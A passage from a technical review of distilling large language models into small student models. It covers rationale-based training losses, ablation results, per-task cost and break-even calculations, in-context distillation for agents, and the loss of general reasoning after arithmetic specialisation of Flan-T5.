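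In the second term, the student predicts the label after reading a rationale. The rationale comes from the teacher during training but from the student itself at test time, and a small student often gets it wrong. The student is never trained to predict the label directly from the question. The two-task loss uses the same label term as ordinary fine-tuning, and the rationales affect the label only through the parameters that the two tasks share.

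Rationales can also dominate the training loss because they can be much longer than labels. They averaged 36 tokens in the three commonsense datasets used in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024). If the loss is averaged over all the tokens together, a one-token label gets about 1/37 of the weight. If the label and rationale losses are averaged separately and added with equal weight (λ = 1), the label gets half.

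Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested how much this matters. They used Chinese tasks such as stance detection and topic classification, with rationales from Hunyuan-turbo, a large model made by Tencent. These are the average scores over five tasks for their smallest student, which had 0.5 billion parameters:

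| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 |
| One string, rationale first | 61.3 |
| One string, label first | 68.1 |
| Two tasks, one average over all tokens | 70.5 |
| Two tasks, a separate average for each | 77.0 |

Only the last method, which uses the loss of Hsieh and colleagues with λ = 1, consistently beat training on labels alone. Treating the explanation as a second task was not enough by itself, because long rationales outweighed the labels in the loss until each task's loss was averaged separately.

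### The ablation

Hsieh and colleagues trained T5 students with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters on four datasets: e-SNLI, ANLI, CommonSenseQA and SVAMP. The first two test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. ANLI is harder than e-SNLI because people wrote its examples to fool models. All results are averages of four training runs.

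To separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the two-task loss, the researchers trained the 220-million-parameter student in several ways on the full datasets. They also swapped PaLM for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training method | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonSenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
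| Rationale and label as one string | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |
| Two tasks, rationales from GPT-NeoX | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |

Training the student to produce the rationale and label as one string made almost no difference on ANLI and slightly lowered its score on CommonSenseQA. Learning the same rationales as a second task raised its ANLI score by 6 points to 49.58%, which is still modest given that guessing scores about 33%.

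The other gains are much smaller. The student answered about 13 more of the 1,221 test questions correctly on CommonSenseQA, and about six more of 200 on SVAMP. Averaging four runs reduces the random variation from training, but both test sets are still small, so these two results are weak evidence. The gain on e-SNLI is only 1.1 points, but with 9,824 test questions it is unlikely to be chance.

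The smaller teacher's rationales gave nearly the same gains on three of the four datasets. On ANLI they produced 4.6 points of the 6-point gain, and most of the gain disappeared only on SVAMP. A developer may therefore not need the largest available model to write the explanations, at least for tasks that involve little calculation.

### Less data and smaller students

Hsieh and colleagues then looked for the smallest share of the training data with which the two-task student still beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. 12.5% of the examples were enough for e-SNLI, 25% for ANLI, 75% for CommonSenseQA and 80% for SVAMP. They also looked for the smallest student that beat PaLM prompted with about ten worked examples.

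| | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonSenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples in full set | 549,367 | 16,946 | 8,766 | 720 |
| Examples needed to beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of them | about 68,700 | about 4,200 | about 6,600 | about 580 |
| Smallest student to beat PaLM, human labels | 220 million | 770 million | 11 billion | 770 million |
| Smallest student to beat PaLM, PaLM's labels | 220 million | 11 billion | 11 billion | none |

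Distilling Step-by-Step reduces the number of labelled questions needed, but the reduction varies widely between datasets. It was large on two, both natural language inference tasks, while on CommonSenseQA and SVAMP a developer would still need at least three quarters of the original data. The e-SNLI figure may also overstate the method's advantage. Hsieh and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter student for at most 10,000 steps of 64 examples, little more than one pass through the full e-SNLI set. With longer training, ordinary fine-tuning might have made better use of the half a million examples.

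On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM after training on only 80% of the training set. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model fell short of PaLM even with all of the data. The students also beat a system in which PaLM generated a rationale for every test question and a small T5 took it as input.

Beating a prompted model is easier than it sounds because the student, like Ho and colleagues' students, has trained on the task. On e-SNLI, a 220-million-parameter student needed only 0.1% of the training set, about 550 questions, to outperform prompted PaLM. This result is better evidence that few-shot prompting suits the task badly than that the student has acquired much of PaLM's ability.

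### What a student needs for each new task

Each student model in these experiments handled one task, so a developer with four tasks has to train and maintain four models and write about ten example rationales for each task. Hsieh and colleagues list the need for these examples as a limitation, and point out that a model can also produce rationales without examples, as Ho and colleagues' teacher did.

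A new task also needs enough questions, even if they are unlabelled. The SVAMP dataset of word problems has only 800 available for training and validation. After training on PaLM's labels and rationales for these, the 11-billion-parameter student scored below PaLM. The researchers suspected that the dataset was too small and added 2,305 word problems from ASDiv, a similar dataset. The student then matched PaLM. A student trained on PaLM's labels alone also improved but still scored below PaLM. Developers with a narrow task may not have a similar dataset to add.

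Label quality also matters. When the 220-million-parameter student was trained on PaLM's labels instead of human ones, with the rationales kept, its accuracy dropped from 89.51% to 82.65% on e-SNLI and from 49.58% to 42.80% on ANLI. Both scores are lower than ordinary fine-tuning achieves with human labels, so the rationales did not make up for the errors in PaLM's answers.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained an even smaller student, a T5 with 60 million parameters. The gain over training on labels alone fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 on ANLI, from 1.1 to 0.5 on e-SNLI and from 1.1 to 0.1 on CommonSenseQA. It held up only on SVAMP, at 3 points. A model of that size may have too little capacity to learn both tasks at once.

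Hsieh and colleagues report no test of whether a student trained on one task does better on another, so their experiments don't measure general ability. Chen and colleagues came close to such a test by trying students trained on e-SNLI on ANLI questions and vice versa, but they measured only calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 and 11.1 points on the original datasets and 9.8 and 12.8 points in the cross tests. Without accuracy figures, we can't tell how much of the skill carried over, and the two datasets contain the same kind of question anyway.

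Explanations can help a student on unfamiliar tasks if it trains on many other tasks. Shi and colleagues trained students on every task in their collection except the one they tested, and adding explanations raised the students' scores on that task to rival those of models ten times larger. Hsieh and colleagues instead trained each student on a single task.

### What the student learns from an explanation

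Hsieh and colleagues suggest that writing the rationale teaches the student the steps between question and answer, and that this guides its predictions. For example, a rationale for a problem about carpeting a room includes the fact that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by damaging the rationales. Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and they trained three small students on commonsense questions, using a single string with the rationale either before or after the label. In some runs they shuffled the words of each rationale into random order. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for one of the students, Microsoft's Phi-1.5:

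| Training target | CommonSenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 67.8 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 70.8 | 63.5 | 80.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.6 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 19.4 | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 72.2 | 69.5 | 81.0 |

Shuffling the words of the rationale ruined the student's performance when the rationale came before the label, because the student had to generate nonsense before it could answer. When the rationale came after the label, shuffled rationales worked almost as well as real ones. The students cannot have learned step-by-step reasoning from words in random order, and they did not need to, because they could stop after giving the label.

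The choice of words did matter. Keeping only the 15 tokens that most influenced the label, out of an average of 36, worked as well as the full rationale. Replacing the rationale with 15 words similar in meaning to the label gave no gain. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the useful tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the rationale supplies words that connect the question to the answer. This would also explain why the student models of Hsieh and colleagues improved without writing explanations at test time, though Wadhwa and colleagues did not test the two-task loss.

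Putting the label first in a single string is less reliable than those results suggest. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it scored 5 points below training on labels alone. Their tests used different tasks, models and language, so it is hard to say which of these caused the different result.

If the explanation works by supplying connecting words, the method should suit tasks where a model can recognise the answer from the question much better than multi-step arithmetic, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such a divide between tasks in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 datasets with up to 20,000 GPT-3.5 rationales each, always placing the rationale before the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four arithmetic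 datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. The gain tended to be larger on harder tasks, judged by the length of Llama 2's explanations and its accuracy after training on answers alone.

Hsieh and colleagues' only arithmetic dataset was SVAMP, whose problems take one or two operations. On GSM8K, a student that has to answer immediately does very badly. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on the reasoning of GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A two-task student would probably have trouble with such problems, because it also answers without writing out any steps. The saving at test time is therefore useful mainly for tasks that do not need written steps.

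The student in the two-task design also produces its explanation and its answer in separate runs, so they may not agree. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the explanations for 50 test questions from each dataset and compared the grades with whether the student's labels were correct. The correlation was 0.66 on CommonSenseQA, 0.12 on SVAMP and 0.05 on e-SNLI, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They added a third term to the loss that rewards the student when its outputs for the two tasks resemble each other. This raised the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter student from 49.58% to 51.20% on ANLI and from 65.50% to 68.00% on SVAMP, but did not change it on e-SNLI. The correlation on SVAMP rose to 0.42.

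### The argument against distilling answers alone

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Position* that leaving out the rationales does lasting damage, even when the student's test scores look good. They focus on business software, where companies often train small models on a large model's answers. They treat the teacher's reasoning R as a step between the question X and the answer Y. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so R remains uncertain even when X and Y are known, written H(R | X, Y) > 0 in information theory. A student trained on answers alone never receives that missing information and has to learn a direct route from question to answer.

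According to Singh and colleagues, a small model often manages this only through "brittle shortcuts". It matches the teacher on typical questions but fails when problems get longer, the wording changes, or familiar parts appear in new combinations. They accept that training on answers is still reasonable for simple tasks, or when rationales are unavailable or unreliable.

Singh and colleagues argue from definitions and proofs and ran no experiments. Their proofs don't establish the claim about shortcuts. One theorem shows that a student makes unavoidable errors when the answer depends on facts that are not in the question and that it cannot look up, but this is true whether or not the student trained on rationales. Another assumes that the student is too small to represent the task. The inequality H(R | X, Y) > 0 is true but proves little, because R includes the teacher's wording and the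 order of its steps, which a student can lose without harm. Losing information could plausibly lead a student to rely on brittle shortcuts, but showing this requires tests on altered or unfamiliar questions.

Some evidence supports this. In Li and colleagues' experiment with edited film reviews, the model trained on rationales lost much less accuracy than the one trained on labels. But worked solutions can also teach shortcuts. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on expert solutions had the highest accuracy on their training problems but did worse on test benchmarks, because they had copied features of the written solutions that did not help them reason.

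*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) includes a direct comparison on shifted data. It sets 3-billion-parameter students trained on rationales and some labels against a control trained only on labels. The scores of the control and the best student were:

| Test set | Labels only | Rationales and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as training data | 0.868 | 0.767 |
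| Shifted: temperature | 0.840 | 0.772 |
| Shifted: unit | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Shifted: noise | 0.752 | 0.641 |

The control scored higher than the student on two of the three shifted sets and about the same on the third, so training on labels alone did not make its performance collapse. Its lead is partly due to its 8,000 labelled records, compared with 2,400 for the student, which also had 778 rationales. The control's score fell more than the student's when the temperature or the unit changed, as Singh and colleagues would predict, but slightly less when the noise changed. The student's scores come from a single training run, so small differences between these drops could be due to chance.

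## What it costs to distil one task

A developer who distils one student per task pays the whole cost again for every new task. The up-front cost F of distilling one task is roughly

F = ℓ(n + m) + nDc + Rt + s

Here n is the number of training questions, m is the number set aside for tuning and testing, and ℓ is the price of labelling one question with its correct answer. The teacher writes D solutions per training question at a price of c each. R is the number of training runs, t is the cost of one run, and s is the cost of evaluation and staff time. Research papers rarely report staff time, although it may well be the largest cost.

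The formula leaves out the cost of pretraining the student, because somebody else has already paid it. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) puts the cost of training Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's open model with 3 billion parameters, at over $1.5 million. It also describes a recipe that produced a 2-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards for less than $6,900 in computing costs, which is still more than three times what Ho and colleagues spent on the API for all 12 of their tasks.

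### The Fine-tune-CoT budget

For *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho and colleagues spent $1,981 on OpenAI's API, including preliminary experiments. Most of that went on running the teacher, which cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for most of the project. They also estimated that labels cost $0.67 per question, which they consider low, if someone earns $20 an hour and labels 30 questions an hour.

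The table applies these prices to five of the datasets. The amounts are calculated from the published prices, not reported by Ho and colleagues. They count only rationale tokens and assume that every rationale reaches the 128-token limit. The datasets came with answers, so the label column shows what new labels would cost.

| Dataset | Training questions | New labels | 1 rationale per question | 64 rationales per question |
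|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 420 | $281 | $1 | $69 |
| SVAMP | 700 | $469 | $2 | $115 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | $5,007 | $19 | $1,224 |
| CommonSenseQA | 9,741 | $6,526 | $25 | $1,596 |
| AQUA | 10,000 | $6,700 | $26 | $1,638 |

For any of these datasets, 64 rationales cost at most about 16 cents per question, a quarter of the price of a label, so it makes sense to generate many rationales for each labelled question. In a preliminary cost analysis, Ho and colleagues found that the most cost-effective combinations of questions and rationales always included more than one rationale per question.

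Using the teacher cost more than these amounts suggest, because each solution took two requests. The second request repeated the question and included the teacher's reasoning as input, to get the final answer. If input tokens cost as much as output tokens and a question took 50 tokens, each solution used up to about 370 tokens instead of 128. The MultiArith samples would then have cost up to about $200, still less than the labels.

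Ho and colleagues skipped diverse reasoning on three large datasets, GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and AQUA. Generating 64 rationales per question for these datasets would have cost up to about $4,460 in rationale tokens alone, more than twice the whole budget.

A solution that fails the answer check costs as much as one that passes. If each attempt costs c and the teacher is right a fraction a of the time, each passing solution costs c/a on average. The teacher solved 76.9% of the training questions in MultiArith, 42.4% in GSM8K and 29.6% in AQUA, so a passing solution cost 1.3, 2.4 and 3.4 times as much as a single attempt.

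Failed attempts waste more money on labels than on tokens. With one attempt per question, about 4,300 GSM8K questions had no usable solution. The failed attempts cost at most $11 in rationale tokens, while new labels for those questions would cost about $2,900. A developer can avoid much of this expense by not labelling the training questions, because Fine-tune-CoT uses their labels only to filter solutions. Guha and colleagues, whose teacher was far stronger, got no benefit from filtering. Without filtering, only the questions for tuning and testing need labels.

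On an unusual task, the teacher may fail so often that sampling becomes a major expense. In *Stratos*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested large models on questions about winning hands in Mahjong. GPT-4o answered 4% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 21%, so GPT-4o would need about 25 attempts for each correct answer. They instead gave the teacher the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. Their student was four times as accurate as GPT-4o, which would still be about 16%. Lee and colleagues found that solutions written this way can make a student worse if it is already good at the task.

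### Choosing, tuning and testing the student

A developer also has to run experiments to choose a teacher and a student. Dai and colleagues built a system that automates the choice. It tries several large models on a sample of the task and picks the cheapest one that is accurate enough as the teacher. It judges candidate students without training them, by putting a larger model's reasoning into their prompts and measuring how much their accuracy improves.

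They tried this shortcut on GSM8K with reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, and also fine-tuned the candidates. The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Student | No help | Reasoning in the prompt | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.8 | 44.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 55.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
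| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 59.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | – | 78.8 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that models below a certain size cannot benefit from a larger model's reasoning, but their results only partly support this. Qwen-2.5-1.5B gained 2 points from reasoning in the prompt but 9 from fine-tuning, and it missed their 65% requirement by a third of a point. The gain from prompting correctly identified the 3-billion-parameter model as the one that would gain most from fine-tuning, but it was a poor predictor of how large the gains would be. A developer who relies on it to choose a student saves some training runs but may reject a usable model. The 8-billion-parameter model scored highest but was too large for the server the researchers had selected.

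Training settings also need testing. Ho and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's service, which made four passes over the data. For open models they used one fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and one batch size throughout. The best settings differed between datasets, even those of about the same size, and accuracy varied considerably from one pass to the next. They therefore advise choosing settings on a separate validation set, which is a set of labelled questions kept out of both training and the final test. At $0.67 each, 200 such questions cost $134.

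The test set needs labels too, and a small test set gives imprecise results. If a student answers half of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 98/√n percentage points. For MultiArith's 180 test questions, that is 7 points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 questions, which cost $670 to label. For MultiArith, a test set of that size would have cost more than the training labels and teacher samples combined.

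### When a student pays for itself

The saving comes later, each time the student handles a query that would otherwise have gone to the teacher. If a use costs c_T with the teacher and c_S with the student, the student has paid for itself after

N = F / (c_T − c_S)

uses. To see what this means at current prices, take a task with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API*, a page from late 2026, lists that large model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so each use costs $0.004. For the student, a reasonable stand-in is the price that Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, give for the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which is $0.13 for input and $0.39 for output. Each use then costs about $0.0002, and the saving is $0.0038.

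Suppose the up-front bill looks like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labels for 1,000 training questions and 500 for tuning and testing, at $0.67 | $1,005 |
| 16 solutions per training question from Kimi K3.1 Pro | $64 |
| Training runs (assumed) | $130 |
| Total | $1,199 |

The savings from using the student cover the cost of distilling it after about 314,000 uses. Each $1,000 of staff time raises that number by about 262,000, so one week of an engineer's work could easily double or triple it.

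Cheaper large models push the threshold up. The next table keeps the student's price fixed and changes only the teacher's, which also changes the price of the 16 solutions:

| Teacher's price per million tokens (input / output) | Up-front cost | Saving per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 / $20 (Ho and colleagues' teacher, 2022) | $1,391 | $0.0158 | 88,000 |
| $2 / $10 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026) | $1,199 | $0.0038 | 314,000 |
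| $1 / $5 | $1,167 | $0.0018 | 642,000 |
| $0.20 / $1 | $1,141 | $0.0002 | 5.2 million |

If the teacher's price fell to a tenth of its current level, the threshold would rise almost 17-fold, because the saving would shrink toward zero while the cost of labels, which makes up most of the up-front cost, would stay the same. If the student's price also fell tenfold, the threshold would rise only about tenfold.

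The teacher is often the wrong comparison, because providers now sell smaller versions of their large models that a developer could use instead. For *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM 5.3 Flash on DeepSWE*, Together AI ran the two models 900 times on a benchmark of software tasks. The smaller one cost 17 times less and solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks at the first attempt. With four attempts per task, the gap was 2.6 points. The result is for one benchmark, and Together AI sells access to models like these. If a ready-made model 17 times cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro were good enough for the example task, each use would cost about $0.00024. The custom student would then save so little per use that it would need about 22 million uses to pay for itself.

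The rule also favours the student by assuming that its mistakes cost nothing extra. If the student is wrong 2 percentage points more often than the teacher and each mistake costs $0.05 to fix, the average use costs $0.001 more and the threshold rises from 314,000 uses to about 425,000. If each mistake costs $0.20, the student never pays for itself.

The second assumption is that the developer pays for the student by the token. A company that rents a graphics card for its own student also pays for the hours when nobody uses it. In the example, 314,000 uses spread over a year save about $100 a month, or 14 cents an hour. That saving would not cover the rent of a card that runs day and night. Students make more sense when the volume is large or when several of them can share one machine. Some companies need a model on their own hardware for privacy, in which case the teacher's API price is irrelevant.

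### Two training runs from 2026

In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) distilled DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple computer. They collected 671 problems from 15 years of a mathematics competition at Northern Kentucky University. DeepSeek-R1 attempted 651 of them, and a second copy of the model checked each solution against the official answer, leaving 594 correct solutions for training. They rounded the student's parameters to four bits each and used LoRA to train a number of parameters equal to only 0.15% of the model's total. Training needed about 12 gigabytes of memory, which a laptop can provide.

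They first ran a test of 1,000 iterations, each of which adjusts the student on a batch of four examples. The loss on held-out problems fell from 0.93 to 0.37 by iteration 200 and then rose to 0.83, while the loss on the training problems approached zero. The student had begun to memorise after at most a couple of passes over the data. The researchers then trained five more students for 200 iterations each, with different random seeds. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

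| Model | Competition problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 64.7 | 70.1 |
| After 1,000 iterations | 67.6 | – |
| After 200 iterations, average of five runs | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.4 | 94.0 |

The gain is small, and the competition score probably exaggerates it because the 651 test problems include those from the training years. On MATH-500, a cleaner test, the student answered about 15 more of the 500 problems correctly. The five runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the random seed made little difference, but the gain might not hold on a new set of 500 problems.

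Baral and colleagues give no dollar figure, but the solutions were probably cheap. If each of the two calls per problem had produced 2,000 tokens, the output would have cost about $26 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, though reasoning models can write many more tokens than that. Writing and checking the solutions took 1,302 calls, while evaluation took about 4,600, because DeepSeek-R1 also judged the answers of seven versions of the student on the competition problems. Finding the right stopping point took 1,000 of the researchers' 2,000 iterations, and the five repeated runs took the rest. A developer who already knew the stopping point would have needed 200.

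Better software for extracting answers might have raised accuracy more than distillation did, and been cheaper. Baral and colleagues read 197 of the student's wrong answers and found 63 in which the mathematics was right but the answer was in a form that the evaluation could not parse, such as an unreduced fraction. Recovering all of these would have raised accuracy by up to 10 points, about twice the gain from distillation.

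They also measured how much a developer loses by making the student write less, which is an obvious way to lower the cost per use. With no limit, the student wrote 220 words on average and scored 69.4%. A limit of 400 tokens cut this to 120 words and 61.9%, which wiped out the entire gain from distillation. At 100 tokens it scored 41.9%. (The scores with a limit cover about 600 of the problems, so they are not exactly comparable.)

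The other run comes from Together AI, which sells fine-tuning. Its *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, replied in Thai when asked for Lao, a closely related language. Together AI used its hosted training service to train the model on Kimi K3.1 Pro's Lao translations. The student reached 93% of the teacher's score and kept its ability in Thai. The account advertises the company's own product, and the 93% is hard to interpret without knowing how good the teacher's Lao is. The result on Thai is still useful, because training on one language could easily have damaged a related one.

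*Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B* (2026), another translation student, indicates how much data such a task may need. KordAI fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA to translate between Thai and English, using about 8,000 translation pairs from a DeepSeek model, without rationales. If the Lao run had used as many pairs, at 150 tokens per translation, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output would have cost about $12. For a language like Lao, paying fluent speakers to check the translations would probably cost far more.

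Distillation can need much more data than these runs used. Fu and colleagues used about 130,000 samples to specialise Flan-T5 models in arithmetic alone, and training a student to imitate its teacher broadly takes data from many more kinds of task.

### Using the teacher's examples without training

A small model can also use a teacher's output without fine-tuning. Sarukkai and colleagues kept the small model unchanged and put the teacher's worked examples into its prompt, which they call in-context distillation. It suits agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and see the result of each step before taking the next.

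The teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the student was GPT-4.1-mini. The teacher first carried out a few hundred tasks, and the researchers stored its observations, reasoning and actions in a searchable database. At every step of a new task, software finds the stored steps most similar to the current situation and adds them to the student's prompt. The student then proposes an action three times. If all three match, the system carries out the action; otherwise it queries the teacher.

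They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 500 stored tasks, and on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, contacts and calendars, with 147 stored tasks. The costs per task use API prices from October 2025:

| System | ALFWorld cost | ALFWorld success | AppWorld cost | AppWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | $0.059 | 89% | $0.589 | 83% |
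| Student alone | $0.018 | 18% | $0.051 | 28% |
| Student with examples | $0.026 | 87% | $0.089 | 55% |
| Student with examples, teacher as fallback | $0.024 | 96% | $0.17 | 66% |

On ALFWorld, the full system cost 2.5 times less than the teacher and succeeded more often. The teacher also reached 94% when it received the examples, so they explain the system's advantage. On AppWorld, the system cost 3.5 times less, but its success rate was only 79% of the teacher's. On the hardest third of AppWorld tasks, it succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 71% for the teacher.

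The 500 ALFWorld demonstrations cost $29.50 up front and save $0.035 per task, so Sarukkai and colleagues calculate that the demonstrations pay for themselves after 843 tasks. Their figure for AppWorld is 207 tasks, but it is valid only if a failed task costs the developer nothing, because the systems being compared don't perform equally well. A developer can start using the system the day the teacher finishes the demonstrations.

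In exchange, the student has to read the examples at every step. Its input grew from about 1,500 tokens per step to about 5,100 on ALFWorld, and from about 6,100 to 17,900 on AppWorld. The total cost rose less than that, because a student with good examples took about 12 steps per task on both benchmarks, compared with 27 on ALFWorld and 19 on AppWorld without them. These costs leave out the discounts that providers often give for input that repeats from one request to the next.

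Giving the student more examples at each step also costs more. On ALFWorld, going from one example per step to four raised the success rate from 75% to 86%, but going from six to ten barely improved it and raised the cost from 43% to 61% of the teacher's. Expanding the database from 20 stored tasks to 500 cut the student's cost from 58% to 43% of the teacher's, because better-matched examples helped it finish in fewer steps.

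A fine-tuned student doesn't need examples in its prompt. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on ALFWorld, and it succeeded on 94% of tasks, about as often as the full in-context system. If it took 12 steps of 1,500 tokens at the ordinary price, each task would cost about $0.008 instead of $0.024. A developer would then recover each extra $1,000 spent on fine-tuning after about 62,500 tasks.

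Fine-tuning can also fail, and a budget should allow for that. On AppWorld, the services that Sarukkai and colleagues tried could not train on the teacher's demonstrations. Llama-3.3-70B did complete training with a falling loss, but then failed every task. Sarukkai and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning agents is difficult, but the failure may have more to do with their setup, since they stopped after a limited development period.

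Examples in the prompt only help if they show what the student needs. The researchers examined 53 AppWorld tasks on which the student failed and the teacher succeeded. Another model traced 48 of these failures to the examples, which in 33 cases left out a necessary operation. In one task, the student had to remove songs from a music queue, and the examples showed how to read the queue but not how to delete from it. A developer who uses this method has to collect demonstrations that cover the task's operations, much as fine-tuning requires a varied training set.

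A teacher can also write tools for the student. In *AgentDistill*, Qiu, Juan and colleagues (2025) had a large model solve tasks by writing small programs, and kept the programs from successful attempts. Another large model then rewrote them in a general form and merged similar ones. Small models such as Qwen3-8B could call these tools without any training. Qiu and colleagues report that small models with the tools came close to a GPT-4o system with ready-made tools on questions about medical images and on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The approach works best when a program can do most of the task. A short program can solve the Game of 24 by trying every combination, so a small model that calls one needs to reason very little.

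## Specialised Flan-T5: better at arithmetic, worse at general reasoning

Fine-tuning can cause a student to lose abilities it had before. Ho, Magister, Hsieh and their colleagues tested their students mainly on the tasks they had trained them for, so their results don't show such losses. In 2023, Fu and colleagues trained small models on grade-school arithmetic and compared their scores on BBH, the suite of varied reasoning tasks, before and after training. GSM8K scores rose at every model size, but BBH scores collapsed.

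Fu and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a model with more than 100 billion parameters has a lot of power but spreads it over many tasks. A model with fewer than 10 billion has much less, but might still do well if training concentrated it on one task. They call this approach model specialisation, and in practice it is ordinary fine-tuning on data for that task.

### The training data

The students were Flan-T5 models with 250 million, 760 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Flan-T5 is T5 after further training on instructions for a wide range of tasks, including some with worked reasoning. The students could therefore do a little step-by-step arithmetic before distillation, when the largest solved 16.1% of the GSM8K test problems.

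The teacher, code-davinci-002, generated 40 solutions to each of the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training questions. Fu and colleagues kept the solutions with the right final answer, which left about 130,000, or around 18 per question. Ho and colleagues' GPT-3 student had trained on perhaps 3,000 solutions to the same questions.

Fu and colleagues presented the training questions in four formats and mixed them:

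| Format | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, answers only | four solved questions with bare answers, then the new question | answer |
| Examples, with reasoning | solved questions with worked solutions, then the new question | worked solution and answer |
| No examples, answers only | the new question | answer |
| No examples, with reasoning | the new question | worked solution and answer |

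### Matching probabilities across two vocabularies

The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens at each step, with the KL divergence as the loss.

Because the two vocabularies differ, Fu and colleagues first had to align the token sequences, and they adapted the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm to do it. Let s be the teacher's tokens, t the student's, and c(sᵢ, tⱼ) the edit distance between two tokens, meaning the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other. The lowest cost f(i, j) of aligning the first i tokens of s with the first j tokens of t is

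f(i, j) = c(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{ f(i−1, j), f(i, j−1), f(i−1, j−1) }

The three options advance by one token in s, in t, or in both. A program computes f for every pair of positions and then traces back the path with the lowest total.

Suppose the teacher's tokens are "seven", "apples" and "remain", and the student's are "seven", "app", "les" and "remain". The path with the smallest total edit distance matches "seven" with "seven", "remain" with "remain", and "apples" with both "app" and "les". The last two matches have a distance of 3 each, for a total of 6, and any other path totals at least 8. "Seven" and "remain" match one to one, so the student trains on the teacher's five probabilities for those tokens and on a hard target for "app" and "les".

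Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities made the training loss fall faster and further than training on the teacher's text alone, but accuracy on validation questions was about the same. Accuracy is the better guide because the two losses measure different things, and it suggests that matching probabilities mainly saved training time. With some 18 solutions per question, the text alone may already have conveyed much of what the probabilities would add.

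### Gains and losses

These are the test accuracies, in per cent, before and after specialisation. "Direct" prompts asked for only an answer, and "step by step" prompts asked for reasoning first.

| Student | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | BBH, direct | BBH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
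| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

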